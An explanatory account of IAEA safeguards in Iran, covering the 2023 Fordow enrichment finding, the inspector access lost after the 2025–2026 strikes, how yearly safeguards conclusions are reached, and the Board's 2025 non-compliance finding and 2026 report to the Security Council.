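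On 21 January 2023, inspectors on one of these visits found that Iran had substantially changed how the cascades were connected. The 60% uranium now came out of the cascade with the modified pipework. Iran then told the IAEA that it had made the switch on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day.

The inspectors returned on 22 January for a scheduled monthly visit and took environmental samples at the point where the operator samples the product. The samples contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%.

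| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Unannounced inspection; Iran changes the connection afterwards |
| 21 January | Unannounced inspection finds the change |
| 22 January | Inspectors take environmental samples on a scheduled visit |
| 23 January | The IAEA writes to Iran that it should have declared the change in advance |
| 1 February | The Director General informs the Board of the change |
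| 20 February | Iran offers an explanation for the particles |
| 26 February | Inspectors sample the cylinder that collects the product |
| 28 February | The Director General informs the Board of the particles |
| 31 May | News agencies report that the IAEA has closed its inquiry |

The Board learned of the new connection 11 days after inspectors found it, and of the particles 37 days after they took the samples. The IAEA's report of 1 February, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), does not mention the particles, probably because the results were not yet ready.

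Iran denied breaking any rule. Its spokesman Nasser Kanaani, quoted by the Iranian Foreign Ministry, said that Iran had notified the IAEA in November, that its declaration had specified all the modes of enrichment, and that nothing found in January contradicted it. The two sides disagreed about how much a declaration of "interconnected" cascades covers. The IAEA's reading seems stronger, because the change altered which cascade delivered the final product, and the agency must know this to decide where to measure and take samples. Iran later supplied updated design information, on 25 January according to the first report to the Board and on 25 February according to the second.

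Iran explained the particles by saying that "unintended fluctuations" in enrichment might have occurred when the plant began making 60% uranium in November or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. Neither event was the switch of 16 January. An accidental overshoot is physically possible, because a cascade enriches uranium further if the operator draws the product off more slowly.

Particles show how highly uranium was enriched but not how much was made. The cylinder was better evidence of the amount because it had been collecting the product since November, and its contents were still at no more than 60%. By mid-February the plant had made about 13 kilograms of uranium at that level. If one of those kilograms had been at 83.7% and the rest at exactly 60%, the mixture would have been at 61.8%. So it is unlikely that much of the more highly enriched uranium went into that cylinder, but the measurement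 doesn't show whether the operator filled another one.

The IAEA closed the inquiry at the end of May after finding Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with the data it had reviewed (Liechtenstein, 2023, *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), a research group in Washington, pointed out that Iran had provided supporting data for this assessment. The IAEA had found nothing to contradict the explanation, but it had not established that the explanation was true.

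### What equipment alone would have shown

Fordow had no enrichment monitor in January 2023. The IAEA installed the plant's first one that spring, and Grossi said it would help the agency detect variations in enrichment faster. A monitor running in January might have recorded the rise to 83.7%, if it was large and long enough to register. It would not have revealed the new connection by itself, because the plant was making 60% uranium before and after the change.

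A camera might have recorded staff working on the pipes, but someone would still have had to work out from the images which way the gas was flowing. Seals could have revealed the change only if the IAEA had put them on the right valves beforehand. A person had to collect the environmental samples, and a laboratory had to examine them. The equipment in place at the time would probably have missed both the connection and the particles.

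Inspectors might have found the new connection even without a surprise visit, because their monthly visit was due the next day. But Iran knew the date and could have restored the declared connection first. If inspectors came only on known dates a month apart, an operator could run a plant in an undeclared way for most of each month.

Unannounced inspections remove that safe period. If each day carries a one-in-seven chance of an inspection, regardless of when the last one took place, then the chance of avoiding one is:

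for 5 days: (6/7)⁵ ≈ 46%

for 30 days: (6/7)³⁰ ≈ 1%

Iran made its change within hours of an inspection, perhaps because it expected some time before the next one, which came five days later. At the plant's average rate, five days was enough to make about 0.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, less than 2% of a significant quantity.

The discovery of the new connection therefore depended on people choosing a day that Iran did not know in advance. The particles support the same point less strongly, because inspectors found them on a scheduled visit, at an obvious place to sample. Finding them required someone on site, but not a surprise visit. The IAEA cited the events at Fordow as a clear sign that it could detect and report changes in good time. However, it had an interest in that conclusion, and one success does not show how many changes inspectors missed.

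A state can also reject individual inspectors. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information to Vienna by mistake. The IAEA returned the pages and expressed regret, but Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors that August. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the inspectors as experienced and calls the decision unjustified.

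### Lost access after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

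Iran may have moved some of the uranium at the start of the attacks. Its foreign minister wrote to Grossi on 13 June that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency derived the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The agency does not know how much of the uranium survived or where it is.

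Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. In September, Grossi and the foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day of a new Board resolution. Even so, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once by the end of February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction, with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the eight facilities that the IAEA had assessed as damaged.

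On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Since then, inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, including visits on 1 to 3 June and 12 to 15 September. They had also visited other facilities between June 2025 and the February strikes, although Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Bushehr was the only facility the IAEA had inspected since June 2025.

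Bushehr, which inspectors could enter, is also the least worrying site, because its running reactor burns Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. The uranium enriched to 60% was at the sites that inspectors could not enter.

### The letter of 29 January 2026

On 29 January 2026, between the two rounds of strikes, the IAEA wrote to Iran asking for access to two undamaged locations where its yearly stocktaking was due. It also asked for reports on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material, so that the two sides could discuss how to verify them. The IAEA warned that without this access and information, it would not be able to conclude that nobody had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use.

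The letter described what the IAEA could infer from the evidence it had, and did not accuse Iran of diversion. The agency's last verified figures were more than seven months old. Nobody from the agency had seen the uranium or received an account of it since then, and more analysis in Vienna could not make up for that.

Iran replied on 2 February that it was considering access to the two undamaged locations, and inspectors visited both in mid-February. One was a waste store at Karaj, a different site from the centrifuge workshop. Iran wrote that threats had made normal safeguards at the bombed facilities "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered the next day that cooperation could not depend on removing perceived threats.

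Commercial satellite images were the one source of information that Iran could not withhold from the IAEA. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran that these images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. The traffic could have been crews clearing rubble or trucks moving uranium. The IAEA acknowledged a similar problem at Natanz and Fordow, where it could see activity but could not confirm its purpose without access. Analysts could use the images to decide where inspectors should go, but Iran did not let the inspectors in.

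### The enrichment plant nobody has inspected

The IAEA has never inspected the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. In March, Grossi had said the IAEA thought a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was there too. If both beliefs are right, the uranium may be in the same tunnels as a plant that could enrich it further. But the IAEA does not know whether the plant ever operated,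 and Iran says the plant was also attacked.

The IAEA might have learned of the plant much sooner under modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021, although the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it unilaterally. The older version requires the information only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. On that timetable, a plant reported on 12 June 2025 could have received uranium that December.

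### Why Iran refuses access

Iran's main argument is that it remains under threat. In November 2026, it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was openly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect and held the victim responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media, so it is a good source for the government's position but not for judging whether the argument is sound.

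Iran also stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse what the IAEA learned. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran nevertheless said it would resume its safeguards obligations in full once legal and practical conditions allowed.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". At the Board on 19 November, they cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

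The concern about attacks has some merit. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in 2025 because of the danger, and the strikes of February 2026 came two days after a round of talks between Iran and the United States. But danger at the sites does not explain why Iran has not filed a written report on its uranium, which would not require inspectors to visit them. It also does not explain why the first step at the new Isfahan plant, examining its design information, has not happened. The IAEA had offered to do this in an office in Tehran.

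Iran's worry about leaks better explains both refusals, because a report giving the uranium's location could help an attacker choose targets. The safeguards agreement still requires the report, and the secrecy would also hide a diversion. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA again called on Iran to account for the uranium and let inspectors return. By then, the agency had gone 17 months without checking material that it aims to verify every month.

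## The yearly safeguards conclusion, from inspection report to Board

The Director General reports to the Board on Iran several times a year. For most states, what inspectors notice is reported more slowly and becomes part of a single-sentence yearly conclusion. An ordinary example is the gap at the illustrative reactor, where one camera lost 18 pictures in a row and so has no record of about three hours.

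### The inspector's report and the statements to the state

The inspector records the gap, and anything that covered it, in her review report. If nothing did, she reports the review as inconclusive. The IAEA stores the original data, so a colleague who doubts her reading can check the pictures.

According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), staff with the relevant expertise assess each piece of information before anyone uses it to evaluate a state. For measurements, they estimate the operator's errors separately from the inspectors'.

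Under paragraph 90 of its model agreement, the IAEA must also report the results of its inspections to the state at agreed intervals. It must give the state its conclusions for each material balance area as soon as possible after verifying the stock and calculating the balance. States with an Additional Protocol receive further statements about the work done under it. In the example, the state would learn from the report of inspection results that the camera evidence was inconclusive. The state can raise any point with the IAEA, usually through the operations division responsible for the country. Both sides then have a written record, which makes it harder for either to change its account later.

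### How an anomaly is resolved

Suppose the inspector also found a record of a flask entering the hall but no record of it leaving. She asks the operator, who produces a transport record showing that it left during the three-hour gap. If inspectors find the flask at the dry store with its seal intact, that resolves the anomaly. If the flask isn't there, the IAEA writes to the state and may send inspectors back.

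Staff in Vienna also raise queries. The IAEA's examples of what can prompt one include an arithmetic mistake in a stock report, a satellite image of a building missing from the state's site map, and a scientific article about experiments with nuclear material that the state never listed. When an environmental sample doesn't match the declaration, staff also look for their own mistakes, such as a wrong label or contamination in the laboratory.

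Sometimes the first sign of an anomaly comes from another government. The IAEA always begins by approaching the state concerned, and says it can resolve most such cases. An anomaly counts against a state only if the IAEA judges, after this exchange, that it indicates a safeguards concern.

The Director General can take a serious case to the Board at any time, without waiting for the yearly conclusion. He did so before the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

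### When inspectors miss a goal

The operator's explanation may settle what happened to the flask, but the IAEA must also record whether its own checks were good enough. For declared plants, it expresses its goals as a probability of detecting a diversion within a set time. In 2014 the time was one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for less sensitive uranium. The probability was 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

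Take the sealed room with 40 cans of plutonium oxide, where four dummies would hide the loss of one significant quantity. To have the required chance of picking at least one dummy, inspectors must measure:

- 17 cans for a 90% chance
- 7 cans for a 50% chance
- 3 cans for a 20% chance

If the plan called for 17 cans but inspectors reached only ten because no licensed crane operator was available, the chance of detection was about 70%. They missed the goal even if all ten cans were full.

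A camera failure has the same effect. If nothing else covered the three hours, the IAEA has not met its goal for the pool until inspectors check the fuel again. The IAEA can also miss its goal when the pictures are complete but nobody reviews them in time. A review four months later can still show that no fuel left, but the limit is three months.

At the end of the year, staff check whether inspectors carried out the activities planned for each state and whether those activities met their objectives, and they can schedule more. The department's quality system requires staff to document failures and find their causes. Staff therefore record a missed goal as a shortfall in the IAEA's work, even when the state did nothing wrong.

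### The state evaluation and its reviewers

The state evaluation group, led by a country officer from the operations division, decides how much the gap matters for the country as a whole. A three-hour gap at one reactor matters little if inspectors later counted all the fuel. It would matter more if trade records also showed the state buying equipment for separating plutonium. The group writes its assessment in a state evaluation report, which then goes to several others in turn.

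| Stage | Who is responsible | What they decide | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspector | What the pictures and measurements show | Inspection report and original data |
| Statements to the state | Operations division | What to tell the state and which questions to pursue | Statements under paragraph 90 |
| State evaluation | Evaluation group; division director approves | How the evidence fits together | State evaluation report |
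| Departmental review | Departmental committee and its subcommittee | Which conclusion to recommend | Recommendation to the Director General |
| Yearly report | Director General | Whether to adopt the recommendation | Safeguards Implementation Report |
| Board discussion | 35 governments | Whether to release the conclusions | Published Safeguards Statement |

The division reviews the report before its director approves it. The departmental committee and a section in the Deputy Director General's office also check the report's quality. The Deputy Director General thus oversees both the people who evaluate states and the people who check their work. Auditors from outside the department provide some independence, but they examine the department's procedures and do not repeat each evaluation.

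The number of reports also limits how closely anyone can read them. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records that staff completed and reviewed evaluations for 183 states in the twelve months to March 2020, or about seven every two weeks. Many of those states have almost no nuclear material, which leaves more time for the rest.

### The Director General's report and the June Board meeting

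The Director General presents the conclusions for all states in the Safeguards Implementation Report. For 2019, reviews continued until the end of March 2020, and the report is dated 29 April. The Board discusses the report in June, so a gap from January 2025 might not come up in that discussion until June 2026, 17 months later. That is too slow for material the IAEA aims to check every month, so the agency relies on inspectors and country officers to raise urgent questions much earlier.

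The Director General asks the Board to "take note" of the report and to authorise the release of its first parts, which contain the Safeguards Statement and some background. The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under the Director General, is responsible for the conclusions, and the Board does not vote on whether each one is correct.

Governments use the discussion to say what they think the conclusions mean. Politics enters openly at this stage, after the Secretariat has settled its wording. On 9 June 2026, Australia expressed "grave concern" about Iran, called on Russia to leave Ukraine, thanked the IAEA for information on its use of AI, and asked for the Safeguards Statement to be published (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

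### Why the wording differs

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew a conclusion for 175 of them (IAEA, 2025). The wording of each conclusion depends on what the state's agreement lets the IAEA check and on whether the IAEA has finished checking.

| Agreement | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
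| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreements covering specified items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
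| Voluntary agreements (the five nuclear-weapon states) | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or was withdrawn as the agreement allows | 5 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 15 |

The second and third rows have the same wording for different reasons. The IAEA has the powers it needs in the 61 states but has not finished evaluating them. In the 31 states, it lacks the access and information to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden, no matter how long it spends on the evaluation.

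The difference between "all" and "declared" can be large. For 2019, the IAEA concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In the same report, it repeated that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The two statements are compatible because the conclusion covered only material that Syria had declared.

Even the broader conclusion goes further than the evidence for it. The IAEA finds "no indication" of diversion or undeclared activity, and from this concludes that all the material "remained in peaceful activities". That inference is reasonable only if inspectors looked hard enough that they would probably have found either one if it had occurred. The IAEA claims to offer credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

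### How much missing evidence costs a state its conclusion

A missed inspection does not automatically weaken the IAEA's conclusion about a state. In 2019 inspectors did not carry out one planned check at a research reactor that held declared nuclear material in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The IAEA weighed everything else it knew about Ukraine and still drew the broader conclusion.

Japan kept the broader conclusion too, although inspectors could not reach the nuclear material in the three damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. By the end of 2019 they had verified about 83% of the material on the site at the time of the 2011 accident. For the rest, the IAEA relied on cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections to make sure nobody could remove it unnoticed.

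Libya lost its broader conclusion the same year. The IAEA could not verify what had happened to nuclear material that Libya had declared at one location, and this had gone on long enough to weaken safeguards there. The IAEA still concluded that Libya's declared material remained in peaceful activities, and it did not accuse Libya of diverting any.

Ukraine has since lost the broader conclusion as well. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) explains that conditions outside Ukraine's control kept the IAEA from verifying some of Ukraine's declared material. The IAEA found nothing there that suggested a proliferation concern, so a state can receive a weaker conclusion because of another state's occupation.

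These decisions look defensible. At Fukushima the IAEA could watch the exits, which partly made up for not reaching the fuel. In Libya the problem was continuing, and the IAEA had no comparable substitute. But the IAEA has not published a rule for how much unverified material, or how long a gap, disqualifies a state from the broader conclusion, so someone has to judge each case.

### States for which the IAEA draws no conclusion

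The 15 states without a conclusion for 2024 all had the original 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. This version suspends both the state's duty to give the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. In 2005 the Board recognised this as a weakness and approved a stricter version.

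The IAEA nevertheless went on drawing conclusions for such states for years. Saudi Arabia still had the original version in 2019, and the IAEA concluded that the country's declared material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA has since decided that it cannot soundly draw this conclusion for a state that need not report its material or let anyone verify it. That decision also puts pressure on governments to update their protocols. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in 2024, and by June 2025 only 13 states still had the old version (IAEA, 2025).

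Three other members of the non-proliferation treaty had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024, so the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about them either. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. North Korea has an agreement, but the IAEA reported in 2020 that it had been unable to verify anything there since April 2009.

More recently, the IAEA drew no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, including its highly enriched uranium. It had warned Iran of this outcome in its January 2026 letter. The IAEA can therefore withhold a conclusion for part of a country's material, which is more informative than giving the whole country a lower grade.

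### The dispute over judgment

Before the IAEA began tailoring its plans to each state, it decided how often to inspect mainly by applying criteria for each type of plant, so two states with the same kind of reactor could expect similar inspections. This was easy to defend as equal treatment, but it gave little weight to what a state might be doing elsewhere, a weakness that Iraq's hidden programme had exposed.

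Under the newer approach, evaluators work out how each state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state with only a reactor. Such a state could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a secret plant, so the IAEA might take samples at research institutes and study the state's scientific work. How intensively the IAEA looks depends partly on an estimate of what the state can build.

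Critics, including Russia, feared that such estimates would make inspections subjective or political. An evaluator might treat a state as uncooperative because powerful governments distrusted it, or give too much weight to intelligence from a rival state. The IAEA also saved money on trusted states. In 2014 the 53 states under the tailored plans held 75% of all safeguarded nuclear material but accounted for only about half of safeguards spending, so the IAEA was spending about three times as much per unit of material in the other states.

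The Secretariat answered in 2013 that it would consider only six factors about a state:

- its type of agreement and current conclusion
- its nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its accounting system
- which safeguards measures the IAEA can use there
- its cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of working there

It said that these left out "political or other extraneous considerations" and that it did not use them to rank states. Governments wanted more detail, and the Secretariat held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014.

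In the report that followed, the IAEA called the list exhaustive and stressed that evaluators study what a state could do without judging its intentions. Very little of the information it used came from other governments, and some of that had proved not to be credible. Evaluators worked in groups and used structured methods meant to limit individual bias.

Cooperation is harder to check than the first four factors, which staff can check fairly easily against documents. Staff can count late reports, but the IAEA also considers how far a state helps to resolve anomalies, and a government that disputes a question may be obstructive or may be right. The Secretariat has promised to assess cooperation objectively, but whether it can do so depends on the procedure it follows.

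Some governments wanted to base conclusions on measurement. The General Conference committee's minutes from September 2014 (IAEA, 2014) record a discussion of draft text that would keep a basic principle as "the primary basis for drawing conclusions". The Secretariat had already given accountancy this role for declared material. But measurements cannot show that a state has no secret plant, so evaluators still have to use judgment to reach the broader conclusion.

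The IAEA has since made the planning more uniform. Experts from the European Commission and 13 states, including Russia, helped it define a model of a secret plant with standard processing times. Evaluators now group each route to a weapon's worth of material by how long it would take (up to two years, two to five years, or longer) and set detection targets accordingly.

The department finalised this procedure in 2024 and had applied it to 45 states by mid-2025, all of them with the broader conclusion. The department says that the results are consistent and reproducible, and that almost all of these states can expect the same number of inspections or fewer. The procedure addresses much of the complaint about planning but does less about the year-end judgment, when reviewers must decide whether a gap like Libya's matters more than one like Japan's. The department had not yet applied the procedure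 to states without the broader conclusion, which are the most likely to suspect bias.

### What outsiders cannot see

Reviewers within the department can compare how different groups treated similar evidence. In 2019 the IAEA expanded peer reviews of its yearly plans and state evaluation reports for this purpose. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the evaluation reports stay inside the Secretariat. The IAEA discusses relevant parts of a state's verification plan with that state, but not with its neighbours.

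Board members receive the full Safeguards Implementation Report, with figures for each state, while the public normally gets only the parts the Board releases. A footnote in the restricted part explains Ukraine's missed inspection in 2019. Outsiders can read it because the website Arms Control Law has a copy. The site also published the 2014 report that describes the review chain.

Even the full report may describe a problem without showing how much it weakened the conclusion about a state. One criticism, in an abstract published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group (FDD, 2017), was that the report no longer showed whether the IAEA had met its quantity and timeliness goals.

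The IAEA has a good reason to hold some of this back, since a state could use a list of missed goals to see where it was least likely to be caught. It could still publish totals, such as how many goals it missed worldwide and how many it later made up. The equipment figures it does publish are less useful. In the year to June 2025, it reported availability above 99.9% for its cameras, detectors and electronic seals. It calculates this from the number of failures per use, so a camera that fails for three hours counts the same as one that fails for three months.

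## The Board's finding of June 2025 that Iran was in non-compliance

The Secretariat draws the yearly safeguards conclusions, but only the Board can find a state in non-compliance, meaning that it has breached its safeguards agreement. The Board's 35 governments decide this by vote. On 12 June 2025 they found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces that inspectors had discovered years earlier. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Critics later claimed that an American company's software had produced the case against Iran.

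### The legal route

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it and report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance, and the IAEA can suspend the state's membership rights. The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council.

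Iran's safeguards agreement also lets the Board demand action it considers essential and urgent (paragraph 18 of the model agreement) and report to the Security Council if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted (paragraph 19).

A finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C requires that the state has broken an obligation. Under paragraph 19, the Board need only find that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This could happen even if the state had broken no rule, for example because of a war.

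### The assessment of 31 May 2025

Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last one, it asked the Director General to produce, by spring 2025, a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The assessment was to use all available information and give a full account of Iran's cooperation, according to the opening of the IAEA's resulting report.

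The main physical evidence was particles of man-made uranium found at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three sites Iran had never declared and inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. Such particles are evidence that nuclear material or contaminated equipment was probably once there, but they can't be used to determine how much. In a statement to the Board on 9 June, published by the IAEA, Grossi said that Iran had repeatedly either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He said Iran had also tried to "sanitize" the sites, which made them harder to investigate.

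The IAEA concluded that the three locations, and possibly others, had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. The assessment was confidential, but Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quoted this conclusion the same day. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) listed a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, among those under investigation.

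Two other findings concerned missing material:

- Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Someone then removed the items, and the IAEA does not know where they went.
- At the Jabr Ibn Hayan Laboratories, Iran had experimented with making uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA's material balance for those experiments still did not close.

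The IAEA could not determine whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. Only the last would mean that Iran still had a hidden stock, and the IAEA needed Iran's help to rule it out. Grossi told the Board that without that help, the agency could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was "exclusively peaceful".

Grossi did not say that Iran was building a bomb. In October 2025 he said that it was not, and complained that people often misquoted the agency, according to Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* (2025). The assessment mostly concerned work that had ended about twenty years earlier. It was more urgent in 2025 because Iran had accumulated over 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which he said the IAEA could not ignore.

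### What the Board added

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. According to DW, 19 governments voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. All of them had received the same assessment, so they disagreed about how to respond to it as well as about the facts.

The text, which the IAEA released the same day, separates the Secretariat's conclusions from the Board's. The preamble notes the Director General's conclusions, and the numbered paragraphs that follow give the Board's findings.

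| Subject | What the Secretariat reported | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared material | Iran had not declared material and activities at three locations | Noted this conclusion |
| Cooperation | Iran gave no credible answers and cleaned up sites | Found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance |
| Diversion | The IAEA could not tell whether the missing material was still outside safeguards | Found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion |
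| Peaceful use | The IAEA could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful | Found that this raised questions for the Security Council |

Grossi did not use the word "non-compliance" when he described the assessment on 9 June. The Board made that legal judgment and also decided that the matter was one for the Security Council.

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019, not on the old programme. This made the finding easier to defend, because the IAEA had a direct record of its unanswered questions but had to infer the existence of a structured programme from particles and other information. Someone who doubted that inference would still have to explain why Iran had not answered.

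The Secretariat also judges whether an answer is credible. Iranian officials who did not know where the particles came from would look much like officials who were hiding the source. The IAEA's evidence that Iran had cleaned up the sites helps distinguish the two, because officials with nothing to hide have less reason to remove evidence during an investigation.

### From the finding to the Security Council

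In June 2025 the Board postponed a decision on the timing and content of a report on Iran to the Security Council. The four sponsors described the delay as giving Iran a final opportunity to cooperate. Iran instead announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow. The bombing and the loss of access followed, and the Board's concern shifted from old traces of uranium to the stock that inspectors could no longer check.

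*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that on 20 November 2025 the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards in full and account for its enriched uranium. On 10 June 2026 the Board passed another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. According to the text published by the IAEA, Iran was to provide complete information on its nuclear material and facilities and give inspectors the access needed to check it. The Board also repeated that the IAEA could not verify the absence of diversion.

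The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. According to a Reuters account in the Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Support had grown since June 2025, but some of the Board's members change every year, so the totals do not show that any particular government changed its mind.

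The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the resolution of that month only recalled it. The date matters because the finding was about undeclared sites and came before the attacks, so the attacks cannot excuse the conduct it covered. They are relevant to the later complaint that Iran had not given inspectors access to the bombed plants.

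A report to the Security Council does not bring a penalty by itself. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered it to stop certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions. In 2026, Russia and China opposed the Board's decision, and either can veto action in the council. Murphy reported that at the Board's November 2026 meeting, the four sponsors were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors.

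### The case for the finding and the case against

In June 2025, the sponsors mainly argued that Iran had had six years to explain the particles. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) records their joint statement, which called the legal basis "ironclad". Talks between Iran and the United States were under way, and some governments worried that a resolution would disrupt them. The sponsors replied that a binding obligation could not depend on separate political considerations, and that any lasting agreement would need Iran's full cooperation with inspectors anyway. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, argued that the Board would undermine its own role by doing nothing in such a clear case.

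Iran answered that nobody had shown any diversion to military use. Its official reply, *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, argued that no credible evidence linked the open questions to a proliferation risk. It also quoted the assessment's own statement that Iran continued to cooperate on routine safeguards. That is a fair point about the declared plants, but it does not explain uranium at undeclared ones. The Board also did not have to prove diversion to find Iran in non-compliance.

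Iran's Foreign Ministry and atomic energy organisation also said, in a joint statement carried by IRNA's *Tehran* (2025), that information fabricated by Israel had shaped the assessment. Israel had an obvious interest in the result, and in 2018 it had publicised files that it said its agents had stolen in Tehran. False documents could mislead analysts about what a site was for, but they would not explain the particles, which IAEA inspectors found themselves. The charge is therefore more damaging to the conclusion about a structured programme than to the finding that Iran had left questions unanswered.

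In September 2026, Russia, China and Iran jointly said that reporting Iran to the Security Council had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026) reported similar criticism from a senior Russian diplomat. Iran's mission to the IAEA also objected that the Board had voted instead of deciding by consensus.

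The legal objection looks weak, because the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance and does not require consensus. The political objection is harder to dismiss, because governments with opposing interests in Iran did vote on the result, and the IAEA's founders gave them that power. The Secretariat's technical work limits what these governments can plausibly claim but does not determine how they vote.

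### Whether the report prepared the ground for the attack

Israel attacked 13 days after the assessment and one day after the vote. On 30 October 2025, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Grossi's "catastrophic statements" had paved the way for the Israeli and American attacks, according to Iran International's *Iran says Grossi’s remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack* (2025).

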